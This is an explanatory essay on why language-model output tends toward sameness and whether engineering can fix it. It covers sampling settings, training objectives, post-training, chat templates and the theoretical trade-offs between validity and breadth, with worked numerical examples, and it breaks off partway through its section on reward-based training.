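# Why technical fixes may not be enough to cure the sameness of AI output, and which regulatory, educational and social measures could complement them

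## The argument and the terms it uses

Output homogenisation is the tendency of AI language models to give similar answers where many different ones would do. For example, a chatbot asked for a metaphor about time may well compare it to a river, and it may make the same comparison when asked again, as may a rival company's chatbot. The term also covers the tendency of people who write with such systems to write more like one another. Computer scientists, linguists, psychologists and lawyers have studied the subject, and they disagree about how large the effects are, what causes them and what to do about them.

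Engineers have ways of making the answers more varied. Some researchers doubt that these will ever be enough, and their doubt fits into an argument of five steps:

1. A language model generates text from probabilities, so it mostly produces probable text.
2. Probable text is typical text: the common phrase, the majority opinion, the standard dialect.
3. Engineers can weaken this tendency but cannot remove it, because it comes from the way the models work.
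4. People and institutions that rely on the same few models spread the typical text further.
5. So variety of style and culture will survive only if regulation, education and social measures join the engineering.

A *complementary measure*, the kind described in the last step, acts on a cause of sameness that changes to the model do not remove. The five steps come from different people, and someone who defends one may have no view on the next or may reject it.

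### How a language model writes a sentence

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and generates text by drawing from those probabilities. Suppose the text so far is "Time is a". The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. To use invented numbers, "river" might get 60%, "thief" 30% and "healer" 10%. The software picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. It takes a handful of draws to produce a sentence and about a hundred thousand to produce a novel.

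Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, pictures the model as a tree. Every fork is a text so far, every branch is a possible next token with its probability, and a finished answer is one path from the root to a leaf. Sameness then means that most of the probability runs along a few paths. The extreme case is *mode collapse*, in which a model puts nearly all its probability on a few answers although many others are acceptable. (Researchers use the term loosely, as Rios-Sialer notes, for quite a range of failures.)

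One setting changes the odds just before the draw. Xie and Xie (2025), in *Variance reduction in output from generative AI*, give the standard formula. If token $i$ has the score $z_i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ is the *temperature*. At $\tau = 1$ the probabilities stay as the model learned them. At $\tau = 0.5$ the 60/30/10 split becomes roughly 78/20/2, and at $\tau = 2$ it becomes roughly 47/33/19. As $\tau$ approaches zero, "river" wins every time. Xie and Xie point out that providers usually choose a value between 0 and 1, for the sake of reliable answers, and that many also throw out all but the most probable tokens before the draw. So some of the sameness comes from a dial that somebody has turned down. How much of it sits in the learned probabilities is a separate matter, since a model that matched human writing exactly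 and drew at $\tau = 1$ would produce "river" just as often as people do.

The learned probabilities come from training, which has two stages. In the first, developers run an enormous collection of text through the model and adjust its parameters (the billions of numbers inside it) so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Resnik (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, defines the goal by treating a language as a probability distribution over strings of words, a language model as a second distribution that engineers build to approximate the first, and a good model as a close approximation. This stage produces a *base model*, which continues text. Given an exam question, it may produce an answer or four more questions, because exam papers usually contain a series of questions.

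*Post-training* is the later training that makes a base model follow instructions and give answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. Developers typically start with examples of good answers. Then they collect ratings of the model's own answers and shift its probabilities towards those that scored well, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In Rios-Sialer's account, the base model exaggerates the dominant patterns in its data, and post-training narrows the output again, deliberately where safety is at stake and by accident elsewhere. The argument's opening step is about prediction, whereas post-training optimises for approval. If most of the narrowing happened during post-training, "it only predicts probable text" would be a poor explanation of it.

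### Who argues what

Xie and Xie, two social scientists, come closest to the whole argument. They call the loss of variety "inevitable" because human beings differ without limit, while a model has a finite number of parameters. It therefore has to treat similar cases as identical, and loses whatever is peculiar to the individual. Cautious temperature settings make this worse. They recommend that providers broaden the training data and personalise their models, but their remedies also go beyond engineering. Providers should warn users that other people may be getting much the same text, and users should write more specific requests and rely on AI less. Xie and Xie do not include regulation among their remedies. The version that the *Chinese Journal of Sociology* accepted, *When artificial intelligence makes everything similar* (2026), also divides the work between providers and users.

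Researchers at the University of Southern California first made a strong claim about the cause of the narrowing, then softened it. In their preprint, *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) attributed the narrowing partly to skewed data but also called it "inherent in the modeling objective itself", because next-token prediction favours probable continuations and smooths over outliers. The journal version, which has the same title, omits that phrase. In it, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) write that the training process *amplifies* the narrowing, which is a weaker claim because a different training process might amplify it less. They do defend the fourth step with some force, arguing that users absorb the models' phrasing and that their writing then becomes training data for later models. But they mostly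 ask for better models, with human diversity as a central criterion in design and evaluation, and mention institutional safeguards only among their open questions.

In 2025, Alvero and co-authors, who study language and society, introduced two terms that support a different view. One, *digital accents*, refers to statistical associations between writers' social identities and features of their writing. Everyone has a digital accent, just as everyone has a spoken one. In college application essays, topics and word choice are more closely associated with family background than standardised test scores are. Most such differences are small, though. In one comparison of how male and female scientists use the past tense, the spread within each group was nearly fifty times the gap between the groups.

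Alvero and co-authors use *homogeneity-by-design* to mean low variation that results from an organisational decision. AI companies want a consistent product that they can sell, and they remember Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that internet users quickly provoked into racist and sexist replies, so they build systems that give similar responses whoever is asking. This matters for the third step of the argument, because if companies chose the sameness, or a good part of it, they could choose otherwise. Alvero and co-authors do imagine alternatives, such as a publicly run model whose default voice is from London on Monday and Miami on Tuesday. They think little of offering accents on request, because they predict that users would still hear the standard voice as the real one.

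The bluntest statement of the claim that no technical fix will be enough comes from the related debate about harmful bias. Resnik argues that such bias follows from what a language model is: "There is no bug to be fixed here." Nurses work in healthcare by definition. Many nurses also wear blue at work, and a nurse is likely to wear a dress to a formal party, but these are contingent facts, and using the last one to guess who at the party is a nurse would be offensive. Word statistics contain all three facts without distinguishing between them, so a model that learns those statistics faithfully doesn't distinguish between them either.

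It is tempting to carry this over to sameness, and I doubt it carries.

A close approximation of human writing reproduces prejudice because the writing contains it, and it ought to reproduce the variety in that writing for the same reason.

Most advocates of the last step work outside computer science. Michal Shur-Ofry, a legal scholar, proposes "multiplicity" as a new principle of AI regulation because existing principles, such as transparency and data security, do not address the problem, according to Hebrew University's *How AI Might Be Narrowing Our Worldview* (2025). Yalda Daryani, a doctoral student in social psychology, led a review of how AI shapes culture worldwide and what policy might do about it, according to USC Dornsife, a college of the University of Southern California.

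### Three levels of sameness

The word "sameness" covers three different things, and a remedy for one may leave the others alone.

*Within-model sameness* is the similarity among one model's repeated answers to the same request, and *between-model sameness* is the similarity among answers to that request from different developers' models. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) looked for both in *Artificial Hivemind*. They drew 50 answers from every model to each of 100 open-ended requests and measured how similar the answers were in meaning. The average similarity between models ranged from 71% to 82%, with some pairs higher still, and some answers shared long stretches word for word. If that finding holds up, a user who is tired of one assistant gains less than expected by switching to another.

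*Population-level sameness* means that texts or ideas from many people become more alike because the people use AI. Measuring it requires comparing what people finally write with and without assistance. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) studies this level mathematically. Writers adapt to a model, the model updates on what they write, and the analysis examines where this process settles. A single shared model can drive diversity very low, while personal preferences and personalised models can preserve it. The analysis covers only features of language, not opinions or reasoning.

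A model's output can be uniform while its users' writing stays varied, and the reverse can also happen. Suppose a thousand students each ask one assistant for the first line of a story. If it gives them all the same line and every student rewrites it beyond recognition, within-model sameness is total, but the stories may still differ. The assistant might instead offer a thousand different lines in the same polished register, and the students might stop using their own. The model would then look varied by most measures, even though the students' writing as a group had lost some of its variety.

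### Measuring sameness

A request for a metaphor might produce the answers "Time is a river", "Time is a stream" and "Time is a thief". *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) defines two common measures that apply to any pair of answers.

Word overlap is the number of distinct words that two answers share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two together. The river and stream answers share three words ("time", "is" and "a") out of five, so their overlap is 3/5, or 0.6. The other two pairs also have an overlap of 0.6, so the average is 0.6.

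The other measure uses *embeddings*. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model assigns to a text, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Jain and colleagues used lists of 3,072 numbers; two will do here. Let the river be (1, 0), the stream (0.96, 0.28) and the thief (0.28, 0.96), again invented. Each list has length one, so the cosine similarity of a pair is just the sum of the products:

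- river and stream: 1 × 0.96 + 0 × 0.28 = 0.96
- river and thief: 1 × 0.28 + 0 × 0.96 = 0.28
- stream and thief: 0.96 × 0.28 + 0.28 × 0.96 ≈ 0.54

The embedding average is about 0.59, nearly the same as the word-overlap average, but the individual values are quite different. By word overlap, the thief is no further from the river than the stream is. The embeddings show two near-duplicates and an outlier, a difference that is lost in the average.

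Researchers who care about style often measure the variance of a feature instead, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Each of the three answers has four words, so their variance in length is zero. Xie and Xie asked ChatGPT to predict the 2004 incomes of 6,041 Americans from only their age, race and gender, and its predictions varied far less than the real incomes. Any sensible predictor would do the same, since the best guess for a group is near the middle of it, so the result shows less about open-ended writing than it seems to. For text, they compared 2,000 real abstracts of scientific papers with versions that ChatGPT wrote from a subject, a title, a summary or the full abstract. The variety came near that of the originals only when the request included the full abstract, which already contained much of that variety.

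Each of these figures needs a suitable baseline. Our three metaphors overlap by 0.6 partly because anyone who answers that request in that form will write "time is a". They are much more alike than a metaphor and a soup recipe, but perhaps no more alike than three metaphors by human writers. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to Jiang and colleagues, who used answers to unrelated requests as their baseline. It finds that much of the similarity is what answers to the same request have in common anyway. Some similarity remains after the fairer comparison, and the paper leaves open whether the "hivemind" is real. The range of 71% to 82% is therefore not the share of content that the models have in common.

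Jain and colleagues compared these measures with what readers notice by having 11 people mark 105 pairs of answers as meaningfully different or not. Embedding distance correlated with the majority verdict at 0.78 and word difference at 0.63, where 1 would be perfect agreement in ranking. AI judges given a definition of "different" for each type of task reached 0.90 to 0.94. But on creative writing, where sameness worries people most, embedding distance (0.79) did better than two of the three AI judges, and the human readers agreed with each other least. The study was small, with 15 pairs per type of task, all from one model.

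### When sameness helps and when it costs something

What counts as a difference depends on the request. Jain and colleagues sort requests into eight types, six of which appear here:

| Request | Difference that matters to the user |
|---|---|
| What is the largest Spanish-speaking country? | None |
| Name one Spanish-speaking country. | Another correct answer |
| How many divisors does 196 have? | Another method, same answer |
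| Why is Isaac Newton famous? | Another factual perspective |
| Tell me a riddle. | Other creative elements |
| What is a good Mother's Day gift? | Another point of view |

More variety for every kind of question would therefore do harm. When Jain and colleagues raised the temperature or asked for "different" responses, the models gave an average of about two different answers to questions that have only one correct answer.

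Many real requests need both consistency and variety. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks how to manage severe chronic pain. The model should give the same facts about drug interactions every time and always refuse to recommend a dangerous dose, but it should suggest a wide range of treatments.

Dialect is a harder case because standard language has uses. Sourati and colleagues grant that it makes coordination easier, can shield people from prejudice against the way they write, and hides personal traits that others might exploit. But standardizing text also removes information, such as the dropped function words and simplified grammar that can be early signs of Alzheimer's disease. The standard is also some writers' own dialect, so a model that turns every text into it leaves their digital accents nearly untouched and wipes out those of others.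 *Standard language ideology*, the belief that one variety of a language is the correct and neutral one, makes that loss hard to see because the result looks like good writing.

### What the argument turns on

How much of the argument holds depends on two questions. The first is whether the sameness is inherent in how language models work or comes from choices about data, post-training and temperature that developers could make differently. The second is whether a more varied model would be enough, or whether people and institutions would still produce similar work with it.

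The answers do not have to go together. If the sameness is a commercial choice, as homogeneity-by-design implies, the third step fails as it stands. Yet the case for regulation might get stronger, because a company that profits from a uniform product has little reason to change it unprompted. If some sameness is inherent but small, the first two steps hold, but very little follows from them unless users' habits make the sameness large.

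## Does predicting probable text by itself produce sameness?

The way developers train base models doesn't imply the argument's first two steps, that prediction leads to probable text and that probable text leads to typical text, though both sound right.

### What the training objective rewards

In the first stage of training, every prediction incurs a penalty. If the model gave probability $q$ to the token that actually came next, the penalty is $-\log q$. With logarithms to base 2, that is 1 bit for a probability of one half and about 3.3 bits for one tenth, and it grows without limit as $q$ approaches zero. The average penalty is the *cross-entropy*:

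$$L(p,q) = -\sum_x p(x)\log q(x) = H(p) + D(p\,\|\,q)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the share of continuation $x$ in the data and $q(x)$ is the probability that the model gives it. The entropy $H(p)$ is the uncertainty in the data, which no model can remove. The last term, the relative entropy or KL divergence, is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. So a model gets the lowest possible penalty when it reproduces the distribution of the data, including rare continuations. Nobody knows the true distribution of a language, as Resnik points out, so developers measure the penalty on a very large sample of text.

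Suppose that writers continue "Time is a" with "river" 50% of the time, "thief" 30% and "healer" 20%. Four possible models would then score as follows:

| Model's probabilities (river, thief, healer) | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 1.49 bits |
| 80%, 15%, 5% | 1.85 bits |
| 98%, 1%, 1% | 3.34 bits |
| 100%, 0%, 0% | infinite |

The model that always writes "river" does worst. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) describes this kind of objective as mode-covering, meaning that it heavily penalizes a model for leaving something out.

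The idea that prediction means averaging fits estimates of a single number, like the incomes that Xie and Xie asked ChatGPT to estimate. But when a language model generates text, it assigns a probability to each possible next word, and there is no average of a river and a thief. An ideal model, sampled at a temperature of 1 with no unlikely words excluded, would produce text exactly as varied as the text it learned from.

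Real base models fall short of the ideal, but often because their text is too unpredictable rather than too uniform. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) tested whether a model's own text is about as unpredictable to it as human text is. They had base models from four families, with up to 72 billion parameters, continue Wikipedia passages, stories and computer programs. The generated text was too unpredictable and became more so as it got longer, and the models tended to drift into incoherence.

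### What happens between the model and the reader

To avoid incoherent text, providers adjust the distribution before the draw, and this does reduce variety. At a temperature of 0.5, the shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. Another common setting, *top-p*, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, and deletes the rest. With $p = 0.8$, the river and the thief are kept because their shares add up to exactly 0.8. The healer is deleted, and the other two rise to 0.625 and 0.375. The chance that two users get the same metaphor rises from 38% to 50% with the lower temperature, or to 53% with *top-p*.

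The loss is larger than a single fork suggests, because the software repeats the cut at every token. If a passage had twenty independent forks like this one, a human writer would avoid the 20% option at all of them only about once in 87 passages. The cut-off would therefore prevent the model from producing nearly 99% of human passages. Real forks vary and are not independent, but the loss compounds in the same way.

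Some of the sameness comes from removing improbable words too crudely. When a document began with "Donald", GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gave "Trump" a probability of 0.96, so top-p sampling with a cut-off of 0.95 removes every other possible next word. Hewitt and colleagues proposed a rule that removes a word only if its probability is low both in absolute terms and relative to how spread out the probabilities are. People found long documents generated this way more plausible than those from top-p, so removing words more selectively doesn't have to reduce quality.

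The sampling setting can even decide whether variety rises or falls. People often cite *model collapse*, the deterioration of models that learn from other models' output, as evidence that prediction narrows language. In an experiment in *Richness Is Not Evenness* (2026), GPT-2 learned from its own output. With a top-p cut-off of 0.8, the chance that two words picked at random were the same rose from about 1 in 115 to 1 in 48. With no cut-off, it fell to about 1 in 190, which means that word use became more varied. This was hardly a success, since the models got worse at predicting real text under every setting.

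Sampling does not explain every kind of sameness. Lee and Jeon (2025), in *Token Sampling Uncertainty Does Not Explain Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models*, had six models write 30-word stories about Black and White men and women. In five models, stories about Black people resembled each other more than stories about White people did. In a different set of five, stories about women resembled each other more than stories about men did.

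The measurements mostly did not support the obvious explanation, that models choose from a narrower range of tokens when writing about marginalised groups. Uncertainty over the next token did not differ by gender in any model. It was lower for Black Americans in two models (consistently across measures in only one of them) and higher in a third. This fits earlier work by Lee, in which changing the temperature did not remove the bias. However, uncertainty per token can miss sameness in content, because a model can vary its adjectives and still give every heroine the same job.

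### The missing author

A model can reproduce the overall mix of writing and still lose the link between a text and the person who asked for it. Suppose that 70% of writers always use the standard dialect and 30% always use another. A model that matches these proportions but has no information about the user will produce the standard dialect for 70% of requests, whoever makes them. The total amount of each dialect stays the same, but speakers of the second dialect now get their own only 30% of the time, and readers can no longer tell anything about the writer from the dialect. The information a text carries about its writer's group falls from 0.88 bits to zero.

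Resnik distinguishes a language's observable words from the hidden events that give rise to them. The writer's identity is one of the hidden things. A perfect model of the words alone would behave as if it picked a writer at random for each answer and wrote as that writer would, keeping to the dialect it started in. Its answers would look varied by any measure of within-model sameness, but its users' digital accents would still be lost.

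This loss does follow from prediction in a limited sense, because a model trained only to predict text cannot tailor its answer to a person if the context contains nothing about them. But a good predictor uses whatever context it gets, so the loss shrinks when the request reveals more about that person. How well this works in practice is a separate question about remedies.

### Rare forms and finite data

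The ideal model discussed so far has unlimited data. Real training data contain many words and constructions only once or twice, and a model can't learn much about how to use them from so few examples.

Cao and colleagues calculate how quickly more data would help. In many kinds of text, the frequency of the $i$-th most common item is roughly proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, where a lower $\alpha$ means more rare items. After $m$ observations, the expected share of items seen exactly once is proportional to $m^{1/\alpha - 1}$, which shrinks as $m$ grows but never reaches zero. In their collection of programs, $\alpha$ was about 1.5, so a thousand times as much data would cut that share to a tenth. In their collection of stories, it was about 1.1, and the same increase would only roughly halve the share.

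In this simplified picture, a generator that draws an item it saw only once can't continue sensibly, because the text that follows is unlike anything in its training. Measurements on real models roughly agreed with this. Larger models were clearly better calibrated than smaller ones on code, but hardly better on prose. This may be why providers trim large models about as much as small ones.

Hewitt and colleagues say a language model behaves like the true distribution blended with a thin, nearly even layer of probability over the whole vocabulary. The layer arises because training heavily penalizes a model for ruling out a token that then appears. It falls mostly on junk tokens, which a cut-off is meant to remove. If the healer is rare enough, it has about the same probability as the junk, so the cut-off removes both.

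Every remedy that Cao and colleagues tested had this drawback. Lower temperatures made the text less disorderly but made the model worse at covering human writing, and so did instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. They also proved that the drawback is mathematically avoidable. Predicting how disorderly the text would become after each candidate token would make it possible to avoid the tokens that lead to disorder without suppressing harmless rare ones. But their procedure needs a separate predictor for every step and every candidate token, so a company could not run it.

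Predicting one token at a time may add a separate problem. Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, start from jokes such as "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The writer has to think of the punchline before writing the setup. The researchers built small puzzles with the same structure. In one, a model must name two "siblings" from a hidden network and then the "parent" that connects them. They measured the share of answers that were correct, distinct and absent from the training data.

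Models trained to predict several tokens together did better on this score than models trained to predict one token at a time, and they copied less from their training examples. This is evidence against next-token training, though the puzzles are very different from ordinary writing. Nagarajan and colleagues say next-token training can learn the task but uses data inefficiently. The better methods also trained models to predict, so the problem is predicting only one token at a time.

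### A theorem about validity and breadth

The worry about rare forms also has a mathematical version. In 2024 Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proposed a game called *language generation in the limit*, in which a language is any infinite set of strings. An adversary secretly picks one language from a list of candidates and reveals its strings one by one, and the generator must answer with new strings from the same language. They proved that some algorithm eventually stops making mistakes, for any list of candidates that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. But to avoid mistakes, the algorithm may restrict itself to a very small part of the language.

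In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) asked whether a generator could have both validity and breadth. *Validity*, which they call consistency, means that as the training data grow, the generator eventually produces only unseen strings from the target language. *Breadth* means that it can produce all of those strings. In their main setting, the training examples are drawn at random from the language.

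A simple example with numbers shows the difficulty. Suppose one possible language contains all whole numbers, while each of the others contains all the even numbers but only the odd numbers up to some limit, which differs from language to language. A generator is trained on many even numbers and the odd numbers up to 99. If the limit is 99, then producing 101 is a hallucination. If there is no limit, a generator that avoids odd numbers above 99 misses half the language. With more examples, the same problem recurs at a higher number. A generator that produces only even numbers never makes a mistake, but it leaves out every odd number in the language.

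The theorem covers every collection of candidate languages that no learner can reliably tell apart from examples alone, which includes most interesting collections. For such a collection, no generator that works token by token can have both validity and breadth, however much computing it does between tokens. If one could, a learner could test which strings it can produce and so identify the target language, which mathematicians already knew to be impossible. Validity and breadth remain incompatible even if the generator may miss any finite number of strings, provided that it eventually settles on a fixed range of output.

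Breadth in the theorem concerns what a generator *can* produce, not how often it does so. A model that answers "river" 999,999 times in a million has full breadth as long as every other answer remains possible. An ordinary language model with no tokens cut off gives every token some probability, so it has breadth in this sense but can also produce invalid text.

The result also depends on the learner seeing no negative examples, meaning strings marked as *not* belonging to the language. With such examples, validity and breadth become compatible for every numbered list of candidates. Kalavasis and colleagues take this as theoretical support for human feedback in post-training, which weakens any attempt to use the theorem to show that engineering can't help.

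In *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2026) measure how much of the target language a valid generator has to miss. They build on their earlier proof that a generator can always cover half of the language on average. Half is the natural upper limit because the adversary can claim about half of the strings first.

However, an average can hide gaps. Suppose we delete a run of consecutive whole numbers starting at each power of two, with 11 deleted from 1,024 onwards, 21 from 1,048,576 onwards, and so on. The gaps keep getting longer, but they make up a vanishing share of all whole numbers. If nearby numbers stand for related texts, a gap is a topic or style that the generator neglects. Kleinberg and Wei proved that for some collections, every valid generator must leave arbitrarily large "sparse holes" like these.

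A follow-up, *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026), shows that when texts vary along two or more dimensions, there may be no single best generator. Doing as well as possible for one target language can mean doing worse for another, so a designer has to decide which to favour. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) shows that the trade-off between errors and coverage also comes in fine gradations, because for every combination of an error rate and a level of coverage, some collection of languages permits that combination and nothing stricter.

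These are worst-case results that assume unlimited data and computing. They support the modest claim that ruling out all errors can reduce coverage of rare forms, even with perfect engineering. This matters for factual text. It matters much less for metaphors, where people complain most about sameness, because a metaphor like "time is a sandwich" may be bad without being a hallucination.

### Where the river comes from

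The most direct evidence that sameness starts before post-training comes from *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026). The researchers first followed four open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, through the stages of post-training. Each model answered the 100 open-ended requests from the "hivemind" study 50 times. The average similarity in meaning between answers was already 0.71 to 0.81 after the first stage, in which models imitate example answers, and 0.81 to 0.84 after the later stages, which use rankings and rewards. Mostly the same requests produced the most uniform answers early on and at the end.

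Fortier and colleagues call the later increases modest. That is fair for the two OLMo models, but less so for the two Tülu models, which rose from 0.71 to 0.81 and from 0.73 to 0.82. The comparison also leaves out the base models, which don't reliably answer requests, so it can't show by itself how much sameness they already had.

Their next experiment tested what the example answers contribute. They trained the base version of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, on about 950 ordinary examples plus 30 metaphors. The metaphors taught the format "[topic] is a [something]" but covered none of the five test topics: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. The model then wrote 100 metaphors per topic. It still favoured a river for time, a photograph for nostalgia, a shadow for doubt and a map for language. Only its answers for hope were fairly varied. On average, the most common metaphor made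 up 39% of a topic's answers.

They then added one metaphor per topic to the training examples. When the added metaphor was the model's existing favourite, its share rose to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. When it was the model's sixth most common choice, its share reached only 1% to 12%.

The last version gave the model deliberately implausible food metaphors, in which time was a sandwich, language a potluck and nostalgia a cupcake from a bakery that had closed. None of its answers used a food metaphor, and it still described time as a river in 48% of cases.

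Fortier and colleagues' conclusion that such training can amplify a preference but not introduce one is too strong, because repeating the sandwich example five to seven times in their own follow-up did introduce one. Five to seven copies is very few compared with commercial training sets, which can contain millions of examples and many repeated habits.

The final experiment went straight to three base models, with no further training. Asked simply to complete "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", they produced a wide range of answers, with time as anything from a rubber band to a worm. Then the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, as an assistant might, and the answers closed up:

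| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |

A few friendly words can make a base model converge almost as strongly as a finished assistant. This is evidence that post-training doesn't cause all of the sameness. It is weaker evidence that prediction is to blame, because the same models gave varied output until the context changed.

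Example metaphors had a similar effect. When the prompt began with three well-known ones, Llama called time a river or a thief in 99% of its answers. With three less conventional ones, it did so in 29%, and its other answers used 26 different images. Clichés are likely to be followed by more clichés, so a model that predicts text well should be more likely to produce one after a prompt full of them.

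The assistant's opening line may work in the same way. Qwen3 converged with the least prompting, and Fortier and colleagues suggest that its initial training may have included more assistant-style text. If so, the model was predicting chatbot prose, perhaps quite accurately.

Attributing the sameness to the prediction objective would require evidence that the models' output is *less* varied than their training text in the same context, and the study did not make that comparison. It also did not ask people for metaphors under the same conditions. In a preliminary check, an image's frequency in the training text could not by itself predict which image would be most common in the output, so the explanation that the model repeats the most frequent phrase is also too simple.

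The sampling settings also affected the results. Nearly all of these results used a top-p cut-off of 0.9. In the fine-tuning experiment, removing the cut-off lowered the favourite's average share from 39% to 30%, while tightening it to 0.7 raised the share to 48%. The study covers only five topics and one kind of task, and the base models were all small.

Other evidence suggests that prediction by itself does not produce sameness. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), larger base models gave answers that were more diverse in meaning, whereas larger post-trained models gave less diverse ones. If prediction itself reduced diversity, larger base models should give less diverse answers, because they predict text better. Fortier and colleagues also suspect that more varied example answers would not help much. But *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*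 (2026), which follows the OLMo 3 family through three lines of post-training, finds that the same method preserves different amounts of diversity depending on the data.

### In what sense the sameness is inherent

Word statistics carry information about where variety belongs. Texts continue "The capital of France is" in one way and "Time is a" in many, and a model trained to match them learns how much the continuations vary in each case. The claim that predicting probable text by itself produces sameness therefore differs from its closest parallel, Resnik's argument about harmful bias, which rests on a distinction that word statistics leave out.

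Another part of the argument carries over better, because post-training usually penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point. Without that penalty, the model can learn to produce gibberish that happens to score well. So if the base model already tends to produce the river when writing in an assistant's voice, later training has limited freedom to change that. The penalty also helps preserve whatever variety the base model has.

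Resnik limits "inevitable" to models as developers now build them, with one huge, unsystematic collection of text serving every user and every purpose. Resnik grants that the conclusion could change if those assumptions did, and says of bias in language models: "It's a fact about their design, and designs can be changed."

Predicting text does not by itself produce sameness, since the objective rewards variety wherever the data contain it. But a model trained on finite text will handle rare forms unreliably, and the available fixes remove good rare forms along with bad ones. When the model doesn't know who it is writing for, it will also write for a general reader. A developer who wants dependable answers from one general model should therefore expect some loss of variety, mostly among rare forms. These limits do not explain why a model would give the most common answer more often than people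 do, unless sampling settings or later training push it that way.

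## How training for helpfulness narrows the range of answers

Post-training can make a model give its most likely answer more often than people would. Post-training usually has three stages: the model imitates example answers, learns from people's preferences, and then practises on tasks that a computer can check. Variety can disappear at any of these stages, for different reasons.

### Imitating example answers

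In the first stage, called supervised fine-tuning, developers collect requests with good answers and train the base model to predict the answers. They use the same cross-entropy penalty as in the original training, so the model again minimises it by matching the full variety of the examples. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that imitation does not inherently reduce variety. Depending on the model and the dataset, the resulting answers can be too uniform or too varied, and fine-tuning can raise or lower their diversity towards that of the examples.

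The range of a model's answers depends a lot on who writes its training examples. Often another AI model writes them, and if that model's answers vary little, a model that imitates them faithfully will also give answers that vary little.

The examples also share a format. Software wraps each request in a *chat template*, a set of markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five post-trained models the same requests with and without the template. Requests without the template produced more varied answers in 41 of 45 comparisons across nine tasks. When Llama 3 8B continued short stories, the average embedding distance between its continuations, a measure of how much they differ in meaning, was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it.

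Replacing the markers with meaningless ones increased variety only a little, and even the plain words "user" and "assistant" lowered it. The layout of a conversation seems to be enough to narrow the answers. This fits the finding by Fortier and colleagues that a friendly opening line makes base models converge.

Deleting the template after training can make the model less accurate, because it then works in a format it was not trained on. In a small model that Yun and colleagues trained, accuracy on school maths fell from 39% to 24%. A version trained on plain requests instead scored 44%, and its answers were more varied than the templated model's on eight of the nine tasks, though it was somewhat worse at programming. The template's effect on variety therefore comes from training, and developers could change it by training the model differently.

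### What the reward formula does

In the second stage, people compare answers and pick the better one. From many such choices, developers build a reward model, which predicts a score $r(x,y)$ for an answer $y$ to a request $x$. They then adjust the language model so that it earns high scores, but subtract a penalty for moving away from a *reference model*, usually the model as it was before this stage. The quantity to maximise is

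$$J(p) = \sum_y p(y|x)\,r(x,y) - \beta\,D(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})$$

where $D$ is the KL divergence and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

It takes only a few steps to find the best possible $p$. Since $r$ equals $\beta\log\exp(r/\beta)$, both terms fit into one logarithm:

$$J(p) = -\beta\sum_y p(y|x)\log\frac{p(y|x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}$$

The values in the denominator do not generally add up to one. Dividing them by their sum, $Z(x)$, turns them into a probability distribution $p^*$, and the expression becomes $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta D(p\,\|\,p^*)$. Only the second term depends on $p$, and it costs nothing when $p$ equals $p^*$, so the optimum is

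$$p^*(y|x) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Ideally, this training multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a popular shortcut that skips the separate reward model, has the same optimum.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, work out what this means for variety by comparing two answers, $a$ and $b$:

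$$\frac{p^*(a)}{p^*(b)} = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(a)}{p_{\text{ref}}(b)}\,\exp\left(\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose the reference model calls time a river 50% of the time, a thief 30% and a healer 20%, and the thief scores just 0.1 higher than the other two. The optimum then depends on $\beta$:

| $\beta$ | River | Thief | Healer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 32% | 19% |
| 0.1 | 33% | 54% | 13% |
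| 0.01 | under 0.01% | 99.99% | under 0.01% |

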